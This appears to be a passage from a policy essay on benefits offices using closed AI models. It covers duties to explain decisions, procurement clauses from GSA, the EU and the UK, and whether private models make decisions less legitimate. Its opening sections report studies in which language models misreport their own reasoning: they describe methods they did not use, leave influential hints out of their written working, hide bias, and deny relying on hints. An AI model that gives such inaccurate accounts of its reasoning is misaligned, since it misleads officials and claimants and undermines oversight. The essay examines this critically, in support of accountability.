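*Dun & Bradstreet* requires an account of the procedure actually applied. Asking a language model is the easiest way to seek one, but the model generates its plausible reasons as it generates any other text, by predicting what comes next. If it writes "refuse" and then drafts the letter, the arguments in the letter can't have caused the recommendation, because they didn't exist yet.

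Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a model describing a method it did not use. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

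Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which ought to help explain the answer, but the working can leave out things that influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written working mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Further training raised the rate at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

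The hints were artificial, and a test without any found much lower rates of failure. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave plausible arguments each time. The researchers measured a rate of 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

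The experiment closest to an authority's work is probably in Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had models screen job applications, and added realistic details such as a company's name and hiring standards. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between otherwise equal candidates of different race or sex, in favour of black and female candidates. Nothing in the models' written reasoning revealed this. A benefits tool with a similar bias, in any direction, could give every claimant written reasons that show no sign of it.

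Asking the model what influenced its answer may not help either. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden found that models denied relying on hints that experiments showed they had used. An official who asks the tool whether a claimant's nationality affected its recommendation should therefore give little weight to a "no".

A model's written reasoning still has some value. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. A claim that depends on a long calculation of income is closer to that case than one that depends on a general impression of medical evidence. The models in the 2025 experiments are also old now, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current models. But an authority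 can't tell from a single well-written explanation whether it is accurate. Some vendors also show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full version.

### Why the vendor can't give a full account either

A vendor has the model's weights and could, in principle, record every arithmetic step behind a recommendation. That record would be a complete causal account, but it would be enormously long, and no step in it would mean "the medical report is too old". It would be an extreme case of the detailed description that the Court of Justice found insufficient.

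A useful account must summarise those steps in terms that people understand. Researchers try to do this by finding patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable concepts and tracing how they affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the result took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. A benefit claim can run to thousands of words, and the office decides 2,000 claims a day. These methods could improve, but the vendor's secrecy is currently only part of the obstacle.

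The office can change one fact in a claim and run it again, even without access to the model's weights. This produces the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested. Suppose the tool recommends refusal in 46 of 50 runs on the original file, but in 9 of 50 when the office changes only the date of the medical report, from three years ago to last month. The office can then tell the claimant that the age of the report made a large difference to the recommendation, and she can get a new report.

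This method has limits too. Testing 20 facts one at a time takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 runs, which is cheap. Testing every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts would take

- 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations
- 1,048,576 × 50 ≈ 52 million runs

so no office will find every case in which two facts matter only together. The tests must also take place while the vendor still serves that version, which is a good reason to run them when the office refuses a claim instead of a year later when the appeal arrives.

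### A file that a tribunal can review

A tribunal that decides a benefits appeal afresh can review the refusal without seeing the model's weights if the office records what went into the tool, what came out and what the official did next. Mushkani's proposed log for public bodies covers the technical part of this record, but the office needs to add what the official did.

| What the file holds | What the tribunal can check |
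|---|---|
| All the evidence, marked to show what the tool received | Whether the tool missed a document |
| The model's name, dated version and settings | Which model produced the output, and whether it had passed the office's tests |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the office told the tool to apply the wrong rule |
| The output exactly as the official saw it | Whether the summary left something out or invented it |
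| The official's changes and own reasons | Whether a person considered the claim, and on what grounds |

Suppose the claimant who can't walk 50 metres had sent a letter from her physiotherapist. The file shows that the tool received the letter, that its summary left it out, and that the official's reasons refer only to the summary. The tribunal can see what went wrong without knowing why the model left the letter out. If the official had instead written that the letter was two years old and a recent examination contradicted it, the tribunal could judge whether that was a good reason.

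The full inputs matter because choosing what to include shapes the decision. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, inevitably make small discretionary choices about which information to use and how to present it. An official who reads only the summary does not see those choices.

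The office's own software can save most of this record automatically, but the official's reasons take more time. If the office refuses 30% of its 40,000 monthly claims and an official spends three minutes on reasons for each refusal, that comes to 600 hours a month, as much time as six officials spend on claims. Letting the tool draft the reasons would save some of that time, but the file would then lose the only part that doesn't come from the model.

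A claimant cannot show from her own file alone that the tool is stricter with one nationality. She also needs the office's test results across many claims, such as those in the dossiers that Caputo proposes. The office's ability to run such tests on the vendor's product depends partly on the audit rights in its contract.

### Reasons written after the fact

Critics can object that the official's stated reasons may reflect how the decision was made no better than the model's do. An official who sees "refuse" at the top of the screen may accept it and then look for arguments to support it. The file would then contain the official's reasons, even though the recommendation caused the decision.

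This objection is partly right, but it also applies to decisions made without AI. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, yet none of them gave its position as a reason. Judges, too, often write their reasons after reaching a view.

The law requires the authority to commit to grounds that others can test, but it has never required a true account of what the official was thinking. A tribunal can ask whether the stated ground is lawful, whether the evidence supports it and whether the office applied it to other people, regardless of what prompted the official to write it.

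For the same reason, courts distrust grounds that appear only once somebody sues. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the English Court of Appeal allowed later evidence to clarify a housing authority's reasons but not to replace them. An office would avoid this problem by completing its file on the day of the decision instead of asking a model for an explanation when the appeal arrived.

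The reply fails when the hidden cause is unlawful. If the model recommended refusal because of the claimant's nationality and the official found a respectable argument for it, testing the argument would not uncover the discrimination. The office can reduce this risk by asking officials to note a provisional view before they see the recommendation, at least for a sample of claims. It can also compare refusal rates with and without the tool. Officials decide 100 claims a day by hand to stay in practice, or 2,000 a month. If the office picks these claims at random and refuses about 30% of them, it can detect a gap of about two percentage points from a month's figures and about 0.6 points from a year's. The yearly figures are enough to reveal a tool that causes one extra refusal in every hundred claims.

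## What can procurement rules and contracts secure?

A public authority needs its supplier's cooperation to test a tool, try a new model before the old one is withdrawn, or move its data elsewhere, and it mostly has to secure that cooperation in the contract. American agencies have usually bought software on the seller's terms. Under the normal rules for commercial products, the government accepts the contractor's standard licence as far as federal law allows, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

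In 2026 GSA, the federal government's purchasing agency, published drafts of its own AI contract terms in March and June and issued a final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, at the end of September. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* called the first draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' obligations when they supply AI to the federal government.

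### Two White House memoranda

In its April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to protect themselves against lock-in by asking vendors for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices. Agencies must also stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

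M-25-22 instructs agencies but does not bind vendors, so each agency has to turn a word like "portable" into a contract term that a supplier will sign. A small procurement team would probably copy somebody else's wording, so a ready-made clause from GSA is useful.

The December memorandum, M-26-04, carries out an executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must obtain at least the vendor's usage policy, a model card (the developer's summary of how it built and tested the model), guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. But OMB steers agencies away from demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. This limit is realistic, since vendors would refuse such demands and few agencies could learn much from the weights.

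The two memoranda don't fit together well. OMB wants models to be portable, but a customer can't move a closed model without its weights. In practice, an agency can expect to take only its prompts, records, test cases and fine-tuning examples to another vendor.

### From "any lawful Government purpose" to the final text

The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing work because of the contractor's or its supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA released the draft on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and its terms would have settled that kind of dispute in the government's favour.

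The ban on refusals could have helped a welfare agency, for example when a content filter blocked a claim file that described domestic violence. But the draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, and models learn many of their refusals in training. The ban would therefore mainly have affected the filters, standing instructions and account rules that companies add afterwards. Vendors that set safety limits this way would still have had to drop them or leave the federal market, and integrators would have had to promise something that only the vendor could deliver.

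The March draft would also have banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-American entity had made or controlled. The ban would have covered open-source components too, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

The June draft dropped both the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. It would have let an agency use the commercially available features it needed for the work in its contract, which presumably meant accepting the product's ordinary refusals. It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" models under American jurisdiction and control. It still required 30 days' notice before a planned material change, such as replacing a language model. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring,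 explains that the draft also protected contractors' trade secrets and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ended a contract for cause.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major problems with the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The June draft was stricter on those principles than the March one because it required contractors to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts to comply.

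GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its normal purchasing regulations that it can use before formal rulemaking and can later rescind. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it at once and decide whether to add it to existing contracts. An agency could therefore have the new terms in one AI contract and a vendor's ordinary terms in another for years. The clause is part of GSA's own purchasing rules, so a state unemployment agency that runs its own tender has to write its own terms.

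The final clause covers more products than the June draft, which left out language models embedded in common products such as word processors. It explicitly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, through which officials often use general assistants. It does not apply when a contractor only uses AI internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, so it might not cover a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot.

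The ban on ideological bias is now mostly gone. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must still provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change, calling the old requirement unworkable both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

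Others still have doubts. The final clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, finds unclear. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version much less harmful but thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Some testing has an ordinary purpose. A tax agency, for example, has reason to check whether a model treats people differently because of their politics. The risk comes from combining a vague standard with the government's right, also in the clause, to suspend a product at any time.

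### What an agency gets, and what it doesn't

| Subject | What the final clause provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of the contractor identifying one | Warning before the change happens |
| Successor model | "Reasonable efforts" to give access to both models for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | A right to keep the old model |
| Retirement by an outside vendor | The contractor passes on the notice within five business days | A guaranteed period with both models |
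| Testing | The agency can run its own automated tests on the system its staff use | A firm duty to supply the testing tools |
| Records | A summary of steps, sources and choice of model, where the system records them | A true account of the model's reasoning |
| Exit | Deletion of data and fine-tuned weights, with written proof | The full cost of a replacement |

Suppose the invented benefits office had these terms, and its integrator noticed that an update had made the tool recommend one extra refusal in every hundred claims. If the integrator took the full seven days allowed to tell the office, the office would have handled 10,000 more claims by then, including 100 with a wrong recommendation. The seven days start only when the integrator identifies the change, so one that tests rarely may have nothing to report for months. The office's own tests would protect it better against such changes,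 but the notice does give it a date from which to recheck claims.

The successor window is more valuable because it lets the office compare two models on the same claims. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, and deciding 1,825 past claims by hand to measure the new model's accuracy takes about 913 hours.

- 913 hours / 5 hours a day ≈ 183 working days for one official
- 183 / 21 days ≈ 9 officials for a major version
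- 183 / 11 days ≈ 17 officials for a minor version

The office could do this for a major version if it planned ahead. Seventeen officials would be hard to spare for a minor version, so the office would probably judge only the claims on which the models disagree, which would take one official about nine days. The clause gives a shorter window for minor versions, presumably because they change the model less, but a vendor's version number is a poor guide to how much the answers on benefit claims will change.

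Integrators cannot control when a developer retires a model. Zava points out that the contractor then only has to pass on the developer's notice and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice. If the integrator takes all five business days to tell the office, 53 days remain, or about 38 working days. Five officials need 37 working days for the full check, so they would only just finish in time. If a reseller between the developer and the integrator also takes five business days, the office has about 33 working days, which is too few. An office can avoid these delays by reading the developer's retirement page itself, if the integrator has told it which model the tool uses.

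The right to run tests may be the most useful contract term. It lets the agency test the system as configured, including the prompt, filters and search index, whereas a demonstration on the vendor's website would test only the model. The benefits office could run the same claim with different nationalities, or check whether the tool still detects a letter from a physiotherapist. The March draft required the contractor to supply interfaces for automated testing, but the final clause requires only best efforts. An office should therefore try the testing route before it signs, as Zava advises.

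The clause requires the summary of an agent's steps to include which model handled a request and which sources it retrieved, and sensibly states that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Knowing which model answered is still useful, especially in products that send easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to a better one. But if the system doesn't record these things when the contract starts, the contractor may promise only to try to develop the feature and offer an alternative in the meantime.

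### Data, portability and leaving

Under the March draft, the government owned its inputs, outputs and "custom developments", including fine-tuned models, while the vendor kept the underlying model. The June draft kept government ownership of data and custom work. However, the adjustments made in fine-tuning a closed model are of no use without the vendor's weights, so owning them mainly lets the agency stop the vendor from reusing them for other customers and demand that the vendor delete them.

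The final clause also defines "government usage context", which extends protection beyond what an agency types to information about how it uses a model. A tax agency that suddenly sent thousands of questions about one kind of offshore trust would reveal something about its next investigation, even if no single question did. Tillipman had proposed a similar definition, and thinks it helps draw the line between protecting the government and making products worse or deterring vendors.

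When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data, fine-tuned weights, search indexes and temporary copies, and document the deletion, unless the agency instructs otherwise in writing. A benefits office or tax agency would often need to give that instruction, because appeals can take years and the logs may be the only evidence of what an official saw when refusing a claim. If the office forgets to export the logs before the contract ends, the contractor could delete records a tribunal needs and still comply with the contract.

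The portability terms in GSA's March draft required contractors to let agencies export their data in open formats such as JSON, with its structure intact, and prohibited proprietary formats that created vendor dependencies. These are good terms, and an authority outside the American government could copy them, but they would do little to reduce the cost of rewriting prompts or retraining officials.

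If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the system, but the final clause caps this at 25% of the order's value. The benefits office pays its integrator £1.4 million a year, so on a one-year order it could recover at most £350,000. Moving to the rival's tool would cost the office £1.5 million. Even if all of that counted as decommissioning, which is unlikely, the office would pay the remaining £1.15 million itself.

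The power to suspend a model has the same weakness. As soon as an office suspends its tool, it starts to fall behind by 1,000 claims a day. Without a fallback, it will hesitate to use the power, and its supplier will know that.

Contract terms also provide little protection against a government order. Standard federal terms excuse a commercial contractor whose failure to perform results from an act of the government in its sovereign capacity. If the June 2026 export directive had stopped a supplier from serving an agency, the agency would probably have had no claim for breach. A contract can still require a supplier to keep a second model ready, because the supplier can do that before any order arrives.

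### European clauses that look towards the citizen

A network of public buyers working with the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025, based on terms that the city of Amsterdam had written for its own purchases. Authorities can choose whether to use the clauses, which come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for others.

The European clauses follow the EU's AI Act. They require the supplier to manage risks, keep logs, document the system and allow human oversight, even where the Act's duties do not yet apply. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 for most listed uses, but an authority that adopts the clauses now can impose them by contract before then.

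The European clauses also require the supplier to help the authority explain individual results, including the main factors and what would have had to be different for another outcome. This closely matches the explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. GSA's clause mainly protects the agency's data and its ability to supervise the product, and has no similar duty towards the person whose claim an official refuses. The European clauses deal mainly with the quality of the system and much less with what happens when a vendor retires the model inside it. An authority could reasonably combine the two, taking the duty to explain from the European text and the period when the old and new models are both available from the American one.

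The model clauses leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the rest of the contract, so an authority that relied on them alone could still have a low liability cap or no right to its own prompts.

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to meet its legal duties. An integrator could use this to ask a model vendor for more than the vendor's standard terms offer. But Article 25 has been postponed, so until December 2027 most integrators can request more but can't use the Act to require it.

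Europe's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits lock-in to cloud services. Customers can leave with at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge for switching. These rules would help the benefits office move its claim records out of a cloud, and they probably cover some hosted AI tools too. They would not entitle the office to a copy of a closed model, because providers do not have to hand over their trade secrets.

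None of this changes which country's government can give a vendor orders. The Commission is trying to address that through its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set "sovereignty" requirements for cloud providers that want to sell to public bodies, according to the law firm Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission also promised to revise the EU's 2014 procurement directives. Under the present rules and international trade agreements, a European authority normally can't reject an American bidder for being American. It has to set a requirement based on what the service needs, such as continued operation if a foreign government orders a shutdown, and apply it to every bidder.

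A sovereignty rule would be a stronger remedy than a contract term because it wouldn't rely on the supplier keeping a promise, but it would also have greater drawbacks. If European clouds don't offer the strongest models, an authority would have to choose between a worse tool and an exemption, and routine exemptions wouldn't reduce the dependence.

### Britain relies on general law and guidance

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which came into force in February 2025, has no special rules for AI, but some of its general rules are useful. For most contracts worth more than £5 million, an authority must set and publish at least three key performance indicators and assess the supplier against them at least once a year, unless indicators aren't an appropriate way to judge the contract.

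The benefits office could use one of the indicators to record how often the tool's recommendations match decisions officials made by hand. At £1.4 million a year, a four-year contract is worth £5.6 million and passes the threshold, but a two-year contract does not. An office that signs short contracts to avoid lock-in would therefore lose the public reporting unless it reported voluntarily.

Authorities can also exclude bidders for serious failures under earlier contracts, which gives suppliers a reason to perform well beyond the fee from one customer. Exclusion is less useful in a market with few suppliers, as the Post Office's continued reliance on Fujitsu suggests. It also leaves in place any system the excluded company already runs for the authority.

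Official guidance goes further than the Act. The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) told buyers to avoid "black box" algorithms and vendor lock-in. The advice predates ChatGPT, and departments that run tools on closed models have in effect set aside the part about black boxes. They may have judged that a good closed model was better than a weaker one they could inspect. That is easier to defend for drafting press releases than for refusing benefits. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells officials to involve commercial colleagues from the start and to have the right expertise. A supplier has no duty to follow either document unless the authority writes the advice into a contract.

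### An integrator can't promise what it doesn't control

Many integrators use a model on the same click-through terms as any other business. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, another law firm's analysis of the March draft, describes a contractor whose relationship with the model's provider depends on such a non-negotiable agreement. If the vendor can change the model whenever it likes, the integrator can't guarantee any stability it promises a public authority.

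GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for the compliance of every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even those it had no direct contract with. In June GSA divided suppliers into four roles and gave each its own duties. Pullin and colleagues still saw a problem with AI providers that have no contract with the government and may not know they are supporting a government contract.

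The final clause drops the four roles. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that a subcontractor is now any firm that supplies the contractor or another subcontractor and handles government data in connection with the contract. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. This follows Nvidia's argument that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The clause would cover a vendor that receives claim files through its gateway, but mostly not a chip maker or the publisher of a downloadable model.

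This seems the right place to draw the line, since a company that processes the files can at least protect them and report what it changes. But the model vendor has to accept the terms. If it refuses, the integrator can look for another route to the model, such as a cloud company with federal contracts, or switch vendors. It could also sign anyway and hope nobody checks. The clause makes this riskier by requiring contractors to use their best efforts to vet subcontractors and to report material violations within 72 hours.

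The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms, so an official who clicks "agree" can't accidentally sign away the agency's rights. But the vendor's ordinary terms can still apply to matters the clause does not cover, such as the price of tokens.

### Strict terms and few bidders

Suppliers can also decline to bid. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged many improvements in the final version but told Will that several areas could still make it harder for companies to take part in the public market.

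Companies have an obvious interest in predicting this, but the concern is real. Suppose three suppliers could do the benefits office's work, and each independently has a 40% chance of accepting a strict clause, or an 80% chance of accepting a milder one. The office gets at least two bids, and so some competition, with probability

- strict clause: 1 − 0.6³ − 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.352, or 35%
- mild clause: 1 − 0.2³ − 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.896, or 90%

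The figures are invented, but they show why GSA might prefer a "reasonable efforts" promise from several suppliers to a firm promise from one. With a single bidder, the office would have little power to negotiate price or other terms. The health department's decision to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition shows that a large buyer can end up in this position too.

GSA made concessions as the drafts progressed, but kept more than the industry's complaints might suggest. Every version included the testing right and the 30 and 15 days with a successor model, though the latter had been only a "reasonable efforts" duty since March. GSA can hold out because vendors want its business, and three of them were willing to sell at almost no charge in 2025 to get into federal offices. Vendors have less reason to court a town council, so it would do better to buy through a large joint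 contract or reuse terms that vendors have already accepted from a bigger customer.

Public authorities sometimes acquire AI without anyone proposing contract terms. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process. Free trials and new features in software a city already uses need no tender. GSA's decision to cover productivity tools should help federal agencies with this problem, at least when they next renew their contracts.

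### Who checks what the vendor reports?

Most of what a public buyer knows about a closed model comes from the company selling it. Vendors write the documents that OMB requires. They also describe their systems' data, performance and limits on a standard fact sheet from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José, California, started in 2023. Under the AI Act, the maker of a benefits tool will normally assess its own compliance, without an outside body.

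Self-reports are useful because a form makes vendors answer the same questions, so buyers can see which ones they left blank, and a false statement in a contract document can have legal consequences. But a vendor can answer honestly and still mislead the buyer. If an integrator reports 95% accuracy, the office needs to know which claims it tested, who decided the right answers, and whether it tested the model version on sale. Few integrators will have tested on claims from the office's own area, because they don't have those claims.

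In a study of agent benchmarks, Rystrøm and colleagues screened more than 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all four of the requirements they had derived from research on public administration. They required a benchmark to test the whole process instead of only the final answer, use realistic tasks, be specific to the public sector, and report measures that matter there. They used a language model for the screening, and experts checked its judgements.

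Even so, an authority can use public benchmark scores to rule out weak candidates, because a model that fails a general test of reading comprehension is unlikely to summarise medical evidence well. The study concerns agents, and a tool that only drafts letters needs a simpler test. But a contract that promises a certain score on a public benchmark gives a benefits office very little protection, because the supplier could keep that promise through every model change while the recommendations on disability claims got worse.

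The requirement to test the process is especially important in administration. Suppose an agent fails to ask a claimant for a missing document but still decides the claim correctly because the document happened not to matter. This would pass a benchmark that scores only the answer. But a tribunal might find that the office had treated the claimant unfairly, and the next claimant's missing document might be the one that proves the case.

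An authority therefore needs staff who can write its tests and read the results. GAO's 2026 audit of AI purchases found too few such staff even at large departments. It recommended that the Pentagon, the homeland security department, GSA and the VA each start collecting and sharing lessons from their AI purchases, which suggests that agencies spending heavily on AI were still learning separately how to buy it.

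GSA's clause would have let the federal disaster agency test a tool itself when it couldn't make its supplier do so after the award. It would not have helped the VA officials who found it hard to set criteria for choosing a vendor. The IRS could gain better rights but have fewer people to use them, because it has lost both AI specialists and procurement staff.

A central team could do part of this work for smaller bodies. For a benefit that many local offices administer, it could write test claims with agreed answers, run them on each new model and publish the results. If 50 offices each did the full check on 1,825 claims, they would spend about 45,700 hours in total, compared with 913 for a central team. Each office would still need to do a small check, because prompts and claimants differ between offices.

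The test claims are useful only if they stay secret, because a model trained on them will get them right without getting better at anything else. The March draft let the government keep its tests and methods private. But the test claims pass through the vendor's gateway each time the office runs them, so their secrecy depends on the vendor keeping its promise not to train on government data.

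## Does a private model make a public decision less legitimate?

Even if the benefits office got every contract term it wanted and its tool made few mistakes, a claimant could object that a private company's model should have no part in deciding whether she receives a benefit. She would be questioning the decision's legitimacy. In *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli defines legitimacy as the moral right and standing to impose decisions on others.

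Legitimacy is different from legality, because a legislature can pass a law that wrongs people, and from public trust, because people can trust a government that deceives them. But some writers think it depends partly on what people can see. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that it depends on whether the people subject to a power can recognise it as rightful, so even an accurate decision looks arbitrary if they can't tell why the system made it.

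Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes between what the powerful do, how they do it and who gave them the right to do it. He uses "legitimacy" for the how and "authority" for the who, but this section uses "legitimacy" for both. A tool's accuracy bears only on what the powerful do.

### Acting in the public's name

Cordelli's argument, which she develops in her book *The Privatized State* (2020), concerns private contractors in general. It runs roughly as follows.

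1. A decision binds people legitimately only if whoever makes it acts in the name of their government.
2. To act in the government's name, an agent needs valid authorisation and must not act for reasons that the authorisation excludes.
3. A private company with discretion acts partly for its own purposes, such as profit, and a democratic government has no right to coerce people for those.
4. So a company that exercises discretion over people does so illegitimately, even if it has a valid contract.

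The second premise is the unusual one. Cordelli imagines a foreign spy who infiltrates a government and does the job impeccably to avoid discovery. The spy's conduct matches the mandate, but Cordelli thinks the spy still doesn't represent the public. An official who works only for the salary does represent the public, because the mandate doesn't exclude wanting to be paid.

Her example is a welfare contractor that had to serve 1,200 people, including some who were hard to place, and find jobs for 10% of the total. It also owed its shareholders a profit of at least 8%. Its managers cut the time caseworkers could spend on each person and steered them towards people who would find work easily. The company met both targets, but none of the hard-to-place people got a job.

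An integrator could face the same conflict. If it earns a fixed fee and pays for every token, it can save money by sending long, complicated claims to a cheaper model. The contract might allow this, but no legislature would accept the integrator's profit margin as a reason to read a disabled person's file less carefully. The argument applies less directly to the model vendor, which sells the same model to thousands of customers and makes no decisions about claimants.

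One reply to Cordelli is that governments have always relied on private software, outside experts and contractors. But Cordelli thinks much of that outsourcing is illegitimate too, so the reply is more useful for showing how much the argument would forbid. Anyone who uses the argument against an AI tool should also be ready to object to a lot of ordinary contracting.

In *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, Maffettone (2024) gives more weight to results. He imagines twenty firms that assess eligibility for a benefit, with applicants free to choose among them, and thinks applicants might have more power there than with a single government office. He argues that they want a quick and fair assessment and care little who provides it. This is a good argument against a general ban on contracting, but a weaker defense of AI tools, because claimants can't choose which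 model reads their file and the office itself has only a handful of strong vendors to choose from.

Officials also make policy that voters never approved. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that policymaking by public bodies faces similar challenges to its legitimacy. Cordelli answers that the public creates public offices for public purposes, whereas a company exists independently and has its own aims.

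One can also accept all of Cordelli's premises and still defend many AI tools. If an official really decides the claim, the company exercises no power over the claimant, and its motives matter about as much as those of a legal publisher whose textbook the official consulted. This argument seems right for a tool that drafts, but it is less convincing for a tool that recommends, particularly in an office that overrules it in only 100 of 40,000 claims. When a tool decides alone and a private integrator has chosen how it works, Cordelli's argument applies fully, and the office can defend itself only by arguing that good results are enough.

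### Explaining power to the people under it

Lazar's argument is about what the public can find out.

1. People who authorise others to govern must be able to tell whether those others have the right to do so and use their power properly.
2. They can tell only if those who govern can explain how they reach decisions and who makes them.
3. AI systems make this harder, because companies keep them secret and because they are complex and hard to interpret.
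4. So relying on them makes government less legitimate, even when the decisions are correct.

Lazar defends the first premise with an imaginary town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter but can't prove the appointment. He thinks the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed, because nobody can check the appointments.

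Lazar wants an explanation that a reasonably competent citizen could understand. It should cover which rules and evidence the system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change to the input would flip the result, and whose choices shaped it. He thinks the government owes this mainly to the whole political community, so a good file for each claimant isn't enough. The benefits office could provide much of this explanation by publishing its prompt and test results.

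Lazar also wants a trail that links each decision to someone with the authority to make it, and that person's authority back to the voters. Keeping this trail would be harder for an office that uses a closed model. The trail has a gap if the vendor moves customers to a new version automatically and nobody at the office has tested and approved it.

Danielle Citron made a related argument about individual hearings in *Technological Due Process* (2008), where she worried that hearing officers presume a computer is right. An expert could challenge that presumption, but American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, and an expert costs too much for one case. If, to use invented figures, an expert costs £50,000 and a claim is worth £4,000, no single hearing would justify the expense. But if the same fault caused 4,800 wrong refusals, the claims would be worth £19.2 million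 in total, and the expert would cost about £10 a person. Authorities therefore have good reason to have experts examine the system itself, outside any one appeal.

In *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo argue that legislatures gave agencies great power because agencies have expertise and respond well to changing conditions. If an office's staff can no longer judge a claim without the tool, there is less reason to trust the office with the decision.

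Critics of Lazar's view say that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that medicine is a special case because researchers can run trials, and patients have good reason to trust doctors, who want them to get better. Nobody can run a trial on bail decisions or find out what a detained defendant would have done if released. The benefits office falls between these two cases, so accuracy is a partial defence for it. The office can compare the tool's recommendations with decisions that officials make by hand, but this only measures agreement with officials, and the office's interests can conflict with the claimant's when money is short.

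AI might also make government easier to understand. Caputo expects courts, legislatures and the public to use it to query large official records at much lower cost. A tribunal could search a year of refusals for a pattern no clerk would have time to find, but only if the office had kept the records and was willing to share them.

The explanation argument is weak when a tool only drafts, because the official's own reasons can explain the decision. If the tool recommends, the public also needs to know how often officials follow it and what happens when they don't. If an office lets a closed model decide, it can explain the decision only with its instructions, tests and logs. These might be enough for a small, routine payment, but hardly for a disputed disability claim.

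### Rules that no legislature passed

A model can also settle small questions of policy without anyone noticing.

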